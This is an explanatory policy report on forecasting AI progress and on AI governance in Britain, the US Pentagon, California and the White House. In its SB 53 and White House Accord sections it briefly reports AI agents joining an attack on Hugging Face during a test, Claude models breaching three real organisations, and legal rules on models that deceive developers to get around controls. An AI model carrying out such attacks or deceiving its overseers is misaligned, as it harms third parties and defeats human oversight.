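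3. They give each model the tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. (A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one.)
4. They calculate the length of task at which the model would succeed 80% of the time, which they call its time horizon.
5. They fit a curve to the best models over time and work out how long the horizon takes to double.

In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Because doublings compound, the gap between projections at the two rates grows over time. The table starts from the 16-minute time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the American company Anthropic, and shows what later models would manage if each rate continued.

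| | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 16 minutes | 16 minutes |
| After one year | 45 minutes | 94 minutes |
| After two years | About 2 hours | About 9 hours |

This is arithmetic, not a forecast, and the researchers warn against treating their curve as a law. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, soon did far better than either trend implied, and the researchers could not yet tell whether this was a single jump or a new, faster trend.

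The measurements have several weaknesses. The suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all of them on every attempt, so the tests can no longer measure how much better it is. The token limit keeps old and new models comparable but understates what an attacker with a larger budget could do. The tasks are also self-contained, whereas a real target may have people defending it. Still, leaving out any single earlier model kept the estimated doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and data on software tasks from METR, an American non-profit, imply 4.2 months.

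### What measurement adds to advice

The AI Security Institute repeats the same test on each new model, so it can update its estimate as new results come in. It revised the estimate after three months and explained soon afterwards why the new one already looked too low. A commission's final report, by contrast, can become outdated, as the American one did after ChatGPT was released. The institute's estimates also let a minister see how large the uncertainty is, which is difficult with wording that fifteen commissioners have agreed on.

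The AI Security Institute's staff also collect their own evidence. They have tested some models before release, while Clifford and the American commissioners had to rely largely on what companies and academics told them. But companies give the institute access to unreleased models voluntarily, and its staff can only measure what they have thought to test.

Like any forecast, the institute's measurements do not determine which goal to set. One minister might respond to a doubling time of 4.7 months by slowing AI development, and another by spending more on defending hospitals and banks. The researchers say their evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold. Somebody else has to decide which capabilities are too dangerous and what should happen when a model has them.

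### From a letter to a goal

The clearest case of the institute influencing a goal came in early December 2026. Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of the MPs who chair other committees, that AI might be approaching a point at which it could improve itself with little or no human involvement. He had asked the institute to publish its letter briefing him on the growing risks. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he called on all nations to accept that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and said he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain led the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. The institute would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

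This was a large change of emphasis. When Burnham took office, AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him, according to the Financial Times, as quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* But the letter was not the only cause. Hackers had just attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, and Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend. In September he had already told the UN General Assembly that Britain was ready to lead work on global AI standards. The letter probably made an existing goal more urgent and specific.

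The attack on the department may have made officials ready to act, as disasters do for American crisis commissions. Those commissions then spend a year or more investigating, whereas the institute already had its evidence. This is a strong argument for keeping a permanent measuring body, though one episode is too little to judge how often it would matter.

There is less evidence that the cyber series changed a goal by itself, and its practical use has been narrower. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on cyber defence.

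### Money without a law

| | Foresight programme | AI action plan | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific enough to check? | No: 27 broad areas | Partly: 420 exaflops and 10 million workers by 2030 | Its measurements are, but "human control" has no agreed test |
| Who accepted it? | Industry, scientists and both main parties | The government that commissioned it | Governments of both main parties support the institute; other countries have yet to agree to the compact |
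| Did it survive a change of government? | Yes, in 1997, with changed aims | Only a change of prime minister | Yes, in 2024; the human-control goal is too new |
| Did money or law stand behind it? | A small fund | Large budgets, but most promises are not in law | £240 million, but no legal power over companies |

The last row matters most for frontier AI. The Conservatives decided against an AI law and left AI to existing regulators, though Taylor Wessing's *UK government's AI SWOT analysis is heavily in favour of AI opportunities* (2025) mentions widespread rumours late in their term that they would legislate on the most powerful models. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the companies that build such models, but Parliament had still not passed them when Burnham addressed the committee in December 2026. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's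 help in evaluating their models. If a company refused to let the institute test a new model, the government would have no AI law to compel it.

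## Government forecasting offices and the record of AI forecasts

The AI Security Institute can tell a British minister what today's AI models can do, but a goal with a deadline also depends on what later models will do. Several governments run offices or platforms that try to make forecasts of this kind. Researchers know a good deal about which forecasting methods work, mostly because American intelligence agencies paid for a large experiment between 2011 and 2015, but much less about whether officials use the results. Forecasts about AI have a poor record so far.

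### Scoring a probability

A forecast can be scored only if its question has a checkable answer and a deadline, both of which "Will AI become dangerous?" lacks. A question that can be scored is "Will Parliament pass a law before December 31, 2027 that lets the AI Security Institute test models without the developer's consent?" The forecaster answers with a probability between 0 and 1, and after the deadline the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

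The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, named after the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. It is the mean of the squared differences between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = mean of (forecast − outcome)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25.

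If the event happens, a forecaster who said 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and one who said 0.14 scores (0.14 − 1)² ≈ 0.74. If it does not happen, they score 0.64 and about 0.02.

Forecasters can't improve their expected Brier score, where lower is better, by exaggerating. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance and says 0.7 can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 1 instead, she can expect 0.3. It takes dozens of questions to tell bad judgment from bad luck, because even a perfectly judged forecast can score badly. An event with a true probability of 14% happens about one time in seven, and a forecaster who said 14% then scores 0.74.

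### The intelligence agencies' tournament

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a tournament with nearly 500 questions on world affairs, such as whether Serbia would become an official candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. Five university-led teams recruited their own forecasters and sent IARPA a pooled probability for every open question each day. The target for each team was to beat the simple average of a control group's forecasts by 20% in the first year and by 50% in the fourth.

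The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project with colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania and Berkeley. The project had about 2,800 volunteers in its first year and collected more than a million forecasts over four years. It assigned volunteers at random to different conditions to test which methods improved accuracy. The project beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, and IARPA then dropped the other teams from its forecasting tournament. *Superforecasting* (Tetlock and Gardner, 2015) describes the project.

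In one condition, a training tutorial of less than an hour taught people, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened before. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that the training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of the four years. Teams, whose members shared information and questioned each other's reasoning online, were on average 23% more accurate than people working alone.

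The third method was statistical pooling. The project gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and moved the result away from 0.5. One formula for this last step is p² / (p² + (1 − p)²), which turns an average of 0.7 into 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. The reasoning is that if ten people each hold a different piece of evidence pointing the same way, each will be cautious, but someone who had all ten pieces would be more confident. The step would make the forecast worse if the ten people had all read the same article.

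*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) compared these pools with prediction markets, where people trade on outcomes and the price serves as a probability. Across 261 events and more than 2,400 forecasters, the markets beat a simple average of people's forecasts, but team forecasts beat the markets after weighting and adjustment.

The project also put the top 2% of its first-year forecasters into teams of their own and called them superforecasters. They had scored 0.25 that year, against 0.37 for everyone else. (The project used Brier's original scale, which runs to 2, so these are 0.125 and 0.185 on the scale above.) Some of that lead could have been luck, but it grew in later years. Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than other forecasters looking 100 days ahead.

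A popular claim is that the project beat professional analysts with access to secret intelligence by about 30%. In *Comparing Top Forecasters and Domain Experts*, Leech and Yagudin (2022) argue that much of the gap came from how the forecasts were pooled. The claim compared the project's best pooled forecasts with prices on the agencies' own prediction market. When researchers compared the project's prediction market with the agencies' market, the volunteers and the analysts did about equally well.

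A more serious limit for anyone planning for transformative AI is that most of the tournament's questions closed within a year. In Tetlock's earlier research on political experts, accuracy fell towards chance at about five years. The tournament shows that governments can get good probabilities for the next year, but it provides almost no evidence that they can do so for 2040.

### Global Trends

The American government's best-known work on the long-term future is the *Global Trends* series, which the National Intelligence Council published about every four years beginning in 1997. The council, which advises the director of national intelligence, looked 15 to 20 years ahead in each report and usually timed it for a new presidential term. The reports did not use scored probabilities. The last edition, *Global Trends 2040* (2021), described five scenarios, from a revival of the democracies to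 a world split into self-sufficient blocs.

Some of the council's warnings look impressive now. In the 2008 edition, it described a pandemic of a new respiratory illness that might well begin in a densely populated part of China or Southeast Asia where people live close to animals. But it gave no probability, and it described many other shocks that did not occur. Scenarios are meant to prepare people for several futures, so scoring them like forecasts would be unfair. For the same reason, nobody can tell from the record whether the council was good at its job.

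In August 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, closed the council's Strategic Futures Group, which wrote the reports, as part of a plan to cut her office's staff by roughly 40%. Her office accused the group of pursuing a partisan agenda and said that its draft of the next report broke the agencies' professional standards. The office did not publish the draft, so outsiders could not judge the accusation. The Office of Technology Assessment had faced a similar charge over missile defence, but outside analysts could review its paper because it had been published. A published record of scores might have given the futures group some protection, since a new director would have had to dispute the scores.

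### Platforms inside and outside government

Britain's Cabinet Office launched an internal forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. Officials answer questions using only public information and are scored on their forecasts. The Economist's *How Spooks Are Turning to Superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021) reported that in the first year 1,300 people from 41 departments and several allied countries made more than 10,000 forecasts, although only about 200 took part regularly. Because the platform is internal, the public cannot see how accurate the forecasts are.

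The American platform began in 2020 as Foretell, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It moved to a University of Maryland laboratory, took the name INFER, and is now part of RAND, where researchers developed the Delphi method. Jason Matheny managed the IARPA tournament, founded the Georgetown centre, sat on the US commission on AI and later became RAND's president.

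Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) explained the Georgetown approach in *Future Indices*. A policy question is usually too broad to score, so the organisers break it into measurable parts. To learn whether the Pentagon and the technology industry are drifting apart, for example, they might ask how many defence contracts large technology companies will win next year. Forecasters answer these narrower questions, and the organisers combine the answers into a signal about the broad one. The weak point is the choice of parts, because even accurate forecasts of all of them can leave out what matters to the policy question.

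### The Pentagon's committee on AGI

In the defence act for 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, Congress ordered the US Defense Department to look at AGI. According to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025), House and Senate negotiators put the AI Futures Steering Committee into the compromise version of the act. Senator Mike Rounds had proposed the committee in a July 2025 bill, *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee* (U.S. Congress, 2025).

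The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead it. The other members are the second-ranking officers of the armed services, four under secretaries, the department's chief AI officer, and others whom the secretary may add. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) gives them six duties:

1. Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that approach or achieve AGI, and for reducing their risks.
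2. Analyse the forecast path, over several time spans, of technologies that could lead to AGI, including new kinds of models, AI agents and chips.
3. Assess how adversaries may develop and use AI, including any pursuit of AGI.
4. Analyse how advanced AI in the department's networks could affect future commanders.
5. Develop a strategy for adopting such AI, covering guardrails, the ability of people to override it, the resources it needs, and "measurable goals" for budgeting.
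6. Analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI and develop defences against it.

The secretary had to set up the committee by April 1, 2026, and it must meet at least once every three months. The deputy secretary must report the committee's findings to Congress by January 31, 2027. The report must be unclassified but may have a classified annex, and the deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part. The committee ends on December 31, 2027.

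Congress asked one group both to forecast and to propose goals, as Japan did with its Fifth Generation committee. Congress did not ask for probabilities. It also left AGI undefined, as Lawfare points out, so the members can't forecast when it will arrive until they agree on a definition.

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by June 30, 2026, that the department had set up the committee or that the committee had met. The department does not have to announce either, so both may have happened. Basumallik and colleagues calculate that the committee may meet only three or four times before its report is due. It has no staff or budget of its own, and they worry that its busy members will hand the work to subordinates, who may produce a report that satisfies Congress but postpones the harder questions.

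On March 3, Senator Jim Banks asked the department for a briefing on the committee within 60 days. His letter, printed in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), includes suggested questions, one of which is how well the department can predict the abilities of Chinese frontier models before their release. The department could answer that by having analysts forecast each model's test results in advance and calculating a Brier score for the forecasts.

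Twelve days after Banks's 60-day deadline passed, the department's chief AI officer, who is a member of the committee by law, testified to a House subcommittee. *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) describes targeting software, drone swarms and AI agents across the department, but does not mention the committee or AGI. In June, the House Rules Committee received an amendment to the next defence act that would create a separate cell to track rivals' progress towards AGI.

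The department's Responsible AI Working Council, a similar body, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, congressional auditors found, and the division behind it had filled three of its ten posts (reported in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026)). The auditors attributed part of the risk to the lack of a charter fixing how often the council should meet. The steering committee's meeting schedule, by contrast, is set by law.

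### Whether officials use forecasts

The public record shows that officials received these forecasts, but it rarely shows that a forecast changed a decision. For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2023), Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz asked national security professionals why the American agencies had not built crowd forecasts into their reports, even though such forecasts often beat ordinary analysis. The obstacles they identify are bureaucratic politics, ignorance of what the platforms could do, and decision-makers' having little interest in probabilities.

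Barack Obama's experience before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound helps to explain the last of these. His advisers' estimates of the probability that bin Laden was there ranged from about 40% to 95%. Obama concluded that the odds were about 50–50 and ordered the raid. He had the estimates when he made the decision, but from a spread that wide he learned mostly that his advisers disagreed. He could act because he was prepared to go ahead at 50%. A minister who receives AGI forecasts twenty years apart has the same problem, but usually hasn't decided what probability would be enough to act on.

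The British prime minister's response to the AI Security Institute's letter in December 2026 is a better documented case of technical advice reaching a leader, though the institute is stronger at measurement than at estimating probabilities.

### METR's time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the measure that people most often use to forecast AI progress. The method is much the same as the AI Security Institute's for cyberattacks, but it uses about 170 tasks, mostly in software, and its main figure is set at 50% success instead of 80%. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which the curve fitted to the model's results predicts a 50% chance of success.

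On a typical curve, a hypothetical model with a 60-minute horizon might succeed on 77% of 15-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 12 minutes. A one-hour horizon therefore does not mean that the model can reliably do one-hour tasks. It also does not mean that the model takes an hour to do them.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but growth soon outpaced that trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about 60 minutes. At the earlier rate, the horizon would have reached roughly 3.3 hours a year later, but METR estimates about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The uncertainty is large. METR's first estimate for that model was 14.5 hours, with a range from 6 to 98, though even the bottom of the range was above the projection. *Time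 Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

By May 2026, METR had estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, the newest model it had tested, and warned that higher values were unreliable with its existing tasks. Those tasks are also more clearly defined than most jobs, because a computer can check the answers.

### Expert forecasts against outcomes

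The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit that Tetlock helped to found, has the best data on how accurate experts' AI forecasts have been. In 2022 it asked superforecasters and specialists for predictions about AI with specific dates. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compares those predictions with what happened. The table shows the probability each group gave to the outcomes that had occurred by mid-2025.

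| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of school competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

For the Olympiad, the specialists' Brier score is 0.84 and the superforecasters' is 0.95, both close to the worst possible score of 1. The specialists' median date for that result had been 2030, and the superforecasters' had been 2035. The four failures are not really separate, since anyone who underestimated AI progress in general would miss all four. Across all the subjects in the tournament, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the superforecasters' general skill gave them no advantage on AI.

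For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Most specialists expected this after 2030, but when researchers ran the test, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already matched such a team.

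Also in 2025, the institute began a standing panel of more than 300 experts on AI, whom it questions repeatedly. In an early round, 23% predicted that AI would saturate FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. QbitAI reported that in September 2026 FrontierMath's owner declared the hardest tier saturated after a model scored 97.6%. The owner had corrected many of the problems since that round, so the comparison is rough. The institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

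People who expected very fast progress have made mistakes too. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. When they graded its predictions for 2025, they found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and many cannot find enough.

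These examples suggest that experts have underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests, and that some AI researchers have overestimated how quickly it would replace workers. A better model is enough to pass a test, but replacing a radiologist also requires satisfying regulators and insurers and doing the parts of the job that no test covers. A government with a goal for transformative AI is concerned with changes in work, where there are fewer resolved forecasts to learn from.

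### AGI dates from 2028 to 2050

Current forecasts for AGI or something like it differ by more than twenty years. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, lists median dates for two AGI questions. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave an estimate in May 2026, according to The Decoder. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives the institute's latest dates.

| Source | Event | Date |
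|---|---|---|
| Clark | An AI model that builds its successor with no human involvement | About 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters at the institute | AI better than a top-10% professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Experts at the institute | The same | 2050 |

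The forecasts differ partly because they define AGI differently. For its later date, Metaculus requires a system that can, among other things, pass a two-hour test of imitating a person and assemble a complicated model car. The institute's definition covers every desk job, so one occupation that is hard to automate could delay AGI for years. Its dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Multiplying that by the 50% chance of AGI by 2050 under this assumption suggests only about a 40% chance by 2050 on the institute's definition, though the result is approximate because the medians come from different answers.

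The wording of a question can change a forecast greatly, even when the definitions are nearly the same. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers about when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The pooled forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, but when they asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. A minister who quotes only one of these dates leaves out how much the forecast depends on the wording.

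The forecasters also disagree about facts. Those who predict early dates expect AI to speed up AI research soon, so that later steps go faster than earlier ones, while those who predict late dates expect limits on computing power, data or adoption to slow progress. The forecasting record can't settle this, because both groups have made predictions that turned out wrong.

### Planning with a twenty-year spread

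A government can decide in advance what it will do when a measurement passes a stated level, so it does not have to choose the right date. US law has done this for unemployment benefits since 1970. When a state's insured unemployment rate reaches 5% and is also at least 120% of its level in the previous two years, extra weeks of benefits begin without a new vote.

The programme also shows how a trigger can fail. After the 2008 recession, unemployment stayed high for so long that it was no longer a fifth above its earlier level, and states were about to lose the extra weeks of benefits with millions of people still out of work. In December 2010 Congress let states compare current unemployment with the previous three years instead of two.

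A trigger for government action on AI has to allow for the time the government needs to respond. Suppose ministers want a trained inspectorate before AI models reach a time horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, and hiring and training take two years. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it will grow about elevenfold in that time, so they must start when it reaches 15.5 hours. If it doubles every four months, it will grow 64-fold, so they must start at 2.6 hours. Frontier models have already passed 2.6 hours, and METR cannot reliably measure much beyond 15.5 hours. A government that waited for clear evidence of a 167-hour horizon would have no working instrument to detect it, so a trigger needs funding for continued measurement as well as a threshold.

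Triggers can use experts' advice on how to respond to an AI capability even when the experts misjudge when it will arrive. In the biosecurity study, the median specialist thought that an AI model matching the virologists would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%, and that safeguards could bring it back to about 0.4%. The specialists' forecasts of when a model would match the virologists were off by years, but their view of what to do was still available when o3 passed the test.

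Some goals need no trigger because they make sense whenever AGI arrives. The US commission's goal of trained staff was one example. The table compares three possible goals.

| Goal | AGI around 2028 | AGI around 2035 | AGI around 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government staff able to test frontier models | Needed immediately | Time to build up | Still useful for weaker models |
| A benefits office that can pay sudden large numbers of claims | Needed immediately | Needed | Useful in any recession |
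| A ten-year plan to train 100,000 programmers | Mostly wasted | Partly wasted | Probably worthwhile |

Under the first two goals, a party that expects AGI in 2028 and one that expects it in 2050 could vote for the same budget for different reasons. Funding the programmers is a bet on slow progress, whereas closing the medical schools' radiology courses in 2016 would have been a bet on fast progress, and patients would be waiting longer for scans today. A government that wants to make such a bet can at least do so in stages, for instance by funding 20,000 programmers at first and deciding on the rest after seeing what the first graduates earn.

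## California's working group and the White House Super Intelligence Force

A government that doesn't know when AGI will arrive can still require the companies building frontier AI to disclose what they learn about its dangers. California's governor signed such a law on September 29, 2025, after a group of academics had recommended much of its content. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary agreement on safety checks. Five days later, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group made up mostly of senior officials, which should report to him on AI's risks in February 2027.

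### The bill that Newsom vetoed

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat. It covered AI models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose model caused catastrophic harm. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic, which had won some amendments, wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

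Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill regulated models by size. He argued that a small specialised model might be as dangerous as a huge one, while a huge one might do only low-risk work such as customer service. He wanted rules based on evidence of what AI could do.

The day he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom named three people to help the state write AI rules: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, the dean of computing at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on the state's supreme court who led the Carnegie Endowment. Li had recently founded an AI company. She had publicly opposed the bill that August, and none of the three had campaigned for it.

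### What the academics recommended

The three leaders and a team of researchers published a draft in March 2025, took public comments for three weeks, and released the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that June. They did not support or oppose any particular bill.

Much of the academics' argument came from history. Tobacco companies knew a great deal about the harm cigarettes did long before the public could prove it, and oil companies privately made good forecasts of global warming. In both cases, outsiders had to rely on companies with a strong reason to keep quiet. The academics thought frontier AI could go the same way, because the developers run most of the tests and hold most of the results. They wanted the state to trust companies but check what they said, and to start early, since early choices become hard to reverse.

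The working group also partly answered Newsom's objection about size. The number of calculations used in training is easy to measure before anyone uses a model, but it is a rough guide to danger, so the group advised against relying on it alone. In the final version, the group wrote that evidence of weapons risks and of possible loss of control had grown since the March draft.

### From principles to SB 53

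Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, in early 2025. At first it contained only whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. In July, about three weeks after the academics' final report, he added rules on disclosure and incident reporting and credited the report for them. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025.

| Recommendation | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model before release |
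| Incident reporting | Developers must tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Developers may not punish safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger, and large ones must offer an anonymous channel |
| Third-party checks | Large developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but need not use any |
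| Thresholds that do not rest on computing power alone | The law covers models that used more than 10²⁶ calculations, with the heaviest duties for developers earning over $500 million a year |

Third-party checks were weakened the most on the way into law. A version of the bill from that summer would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement shortly before the final vote. The law also lacks the legal protection the academics had wanted for independent researchers who test models in good faith. Its whistleblower rules protect employees whose work concerns safety, although the academics had seen advantages in covering contractors too. An engineer on another team who noticed a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

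SB 53 also lacks SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its rules on liability for harm. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. The law bars cities and counties from writing new rules of their own on how developers manage catastrophic risk. The public computing cluster depends on funding that legislators would have to approve separately.

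### The first year of the law

The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and the largest developers published frameworks. That February the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against the model pursuing its own aims, because OpenAI had treated it as a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

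The dispute exposes a weakness in the law, because the state judges only whether a company did what it had published, not whether its safeguards are good enough. A company that promises a lot can therefore get into more trouble than one that promises little. Before 2026, however, a company could ignore its own framework without breaking any law written for frontier AI, and the Midas Project could only have complained of hypocrisy.

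The definition of an incident may be a bigger problem. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) found that in July 2026 about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The legislators were thinking of mass casualties. The break-in was the most alarming event of the law's first year, but it physically hurt no one and probably would not have qualified on its own.

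The public cannot yet see how many incidents companies have reported, because the emergency office's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027.

### Whether the academics changed the outcome

The evidence that the academics influenced California's law is mostly timing and the credit they received. Wiener expanded his bill into a frontier AI law within weeks of their report and said he had followed it. Newsom, who had rejected a frontier AI bill in 2024, signed this one in 2025, and his office described it as building on the report.

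But SB 1047 already contained safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the public computing cluster, so the academics recommended several measures that the legislature had passed the year before. Leading developers had also promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, so the disclosure rules legally required roughly what they had already agreed to do. SB 53 omits the parts of SB 1047 that companies had fought hardest in 2024. Anthropic endorsed the new bill before it passed.

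SB 53 keeps the fault that Newsom gave as his reason for vetoing the earlier bill. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, and small specialised models still fall outside it. The burden on companies changed far more than the method of choosing which models to cover. This suggests that the burden had been the real obstacle to his signature, and that the academics' analysis had not settled the matter for him.

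The academics probably did more to make a compromise respectable than to shape its contents. This fits Tama's account of commissions, which he says mainly make old ideas safe to support. Without the report, Newsom would have had to explain why he was signing much of what he had vetoed. The US Senate also helped on July 1, 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws that Republicans had tried to put into a budget bill. States could then legislate without expecting Congress to override their laws within weeks.

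### Federal pressure on state laws

The Trump administration pursued the same goal by executive order that December. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) announced a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directed the commerce secretary to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws conflicted with national policy. An executive order can't repeal SB 53, because only Congress or a court can override a state law, but it can make such laws more expensive for states to keep.

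The federal government's own requests to companies were mild. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government a month of access to advanced models before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

### The White House Accord

The summer's incidents included OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that developers could evaluate new models properly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him, according to *Trump launches Super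 Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026).

On September 29 Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company promised four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
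2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
3. An external auditor or evaluator that checks them independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives the auditors' findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Companies already use much the same structure for their accounts. A finance department keeps the books, internal auditors check them, an outside firm checks them again, and a committee of the board reads the results. But outside accountants follow common standards, and American law requires public companies to hire them. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that under the Accord, companies choose their own evaluators, and there is no government-appointed auditor or single method of testing. A company that passes its own audit might therefore fail another company's.

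The signers wrote that as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The Accord is a weaker commitment than SB 53, but it includes the outside audit that California's legislators removed. Amazon and Microsoft, which also develop and sell AI models, are not among the six signatories.

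### A new name for AI

On the day of the Accord, Trump also ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in its reports, websites and letters. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents this as the start of an "Era of Super Intelligence". Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical AI far better than people at nearly everything, but the order gives "Super Intelligence" the existing legal definition of AI. That definition, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, including a program that recommends films.

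Trump's science adviser had 60 days, until November 28, to propose wording for a new legal definition, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. The choice could matter a great deal because, under the current wording, an official who sets a goal of leading the world could mean leading in film recommendations and spam filters or being first to build a machine that outperforms every human.

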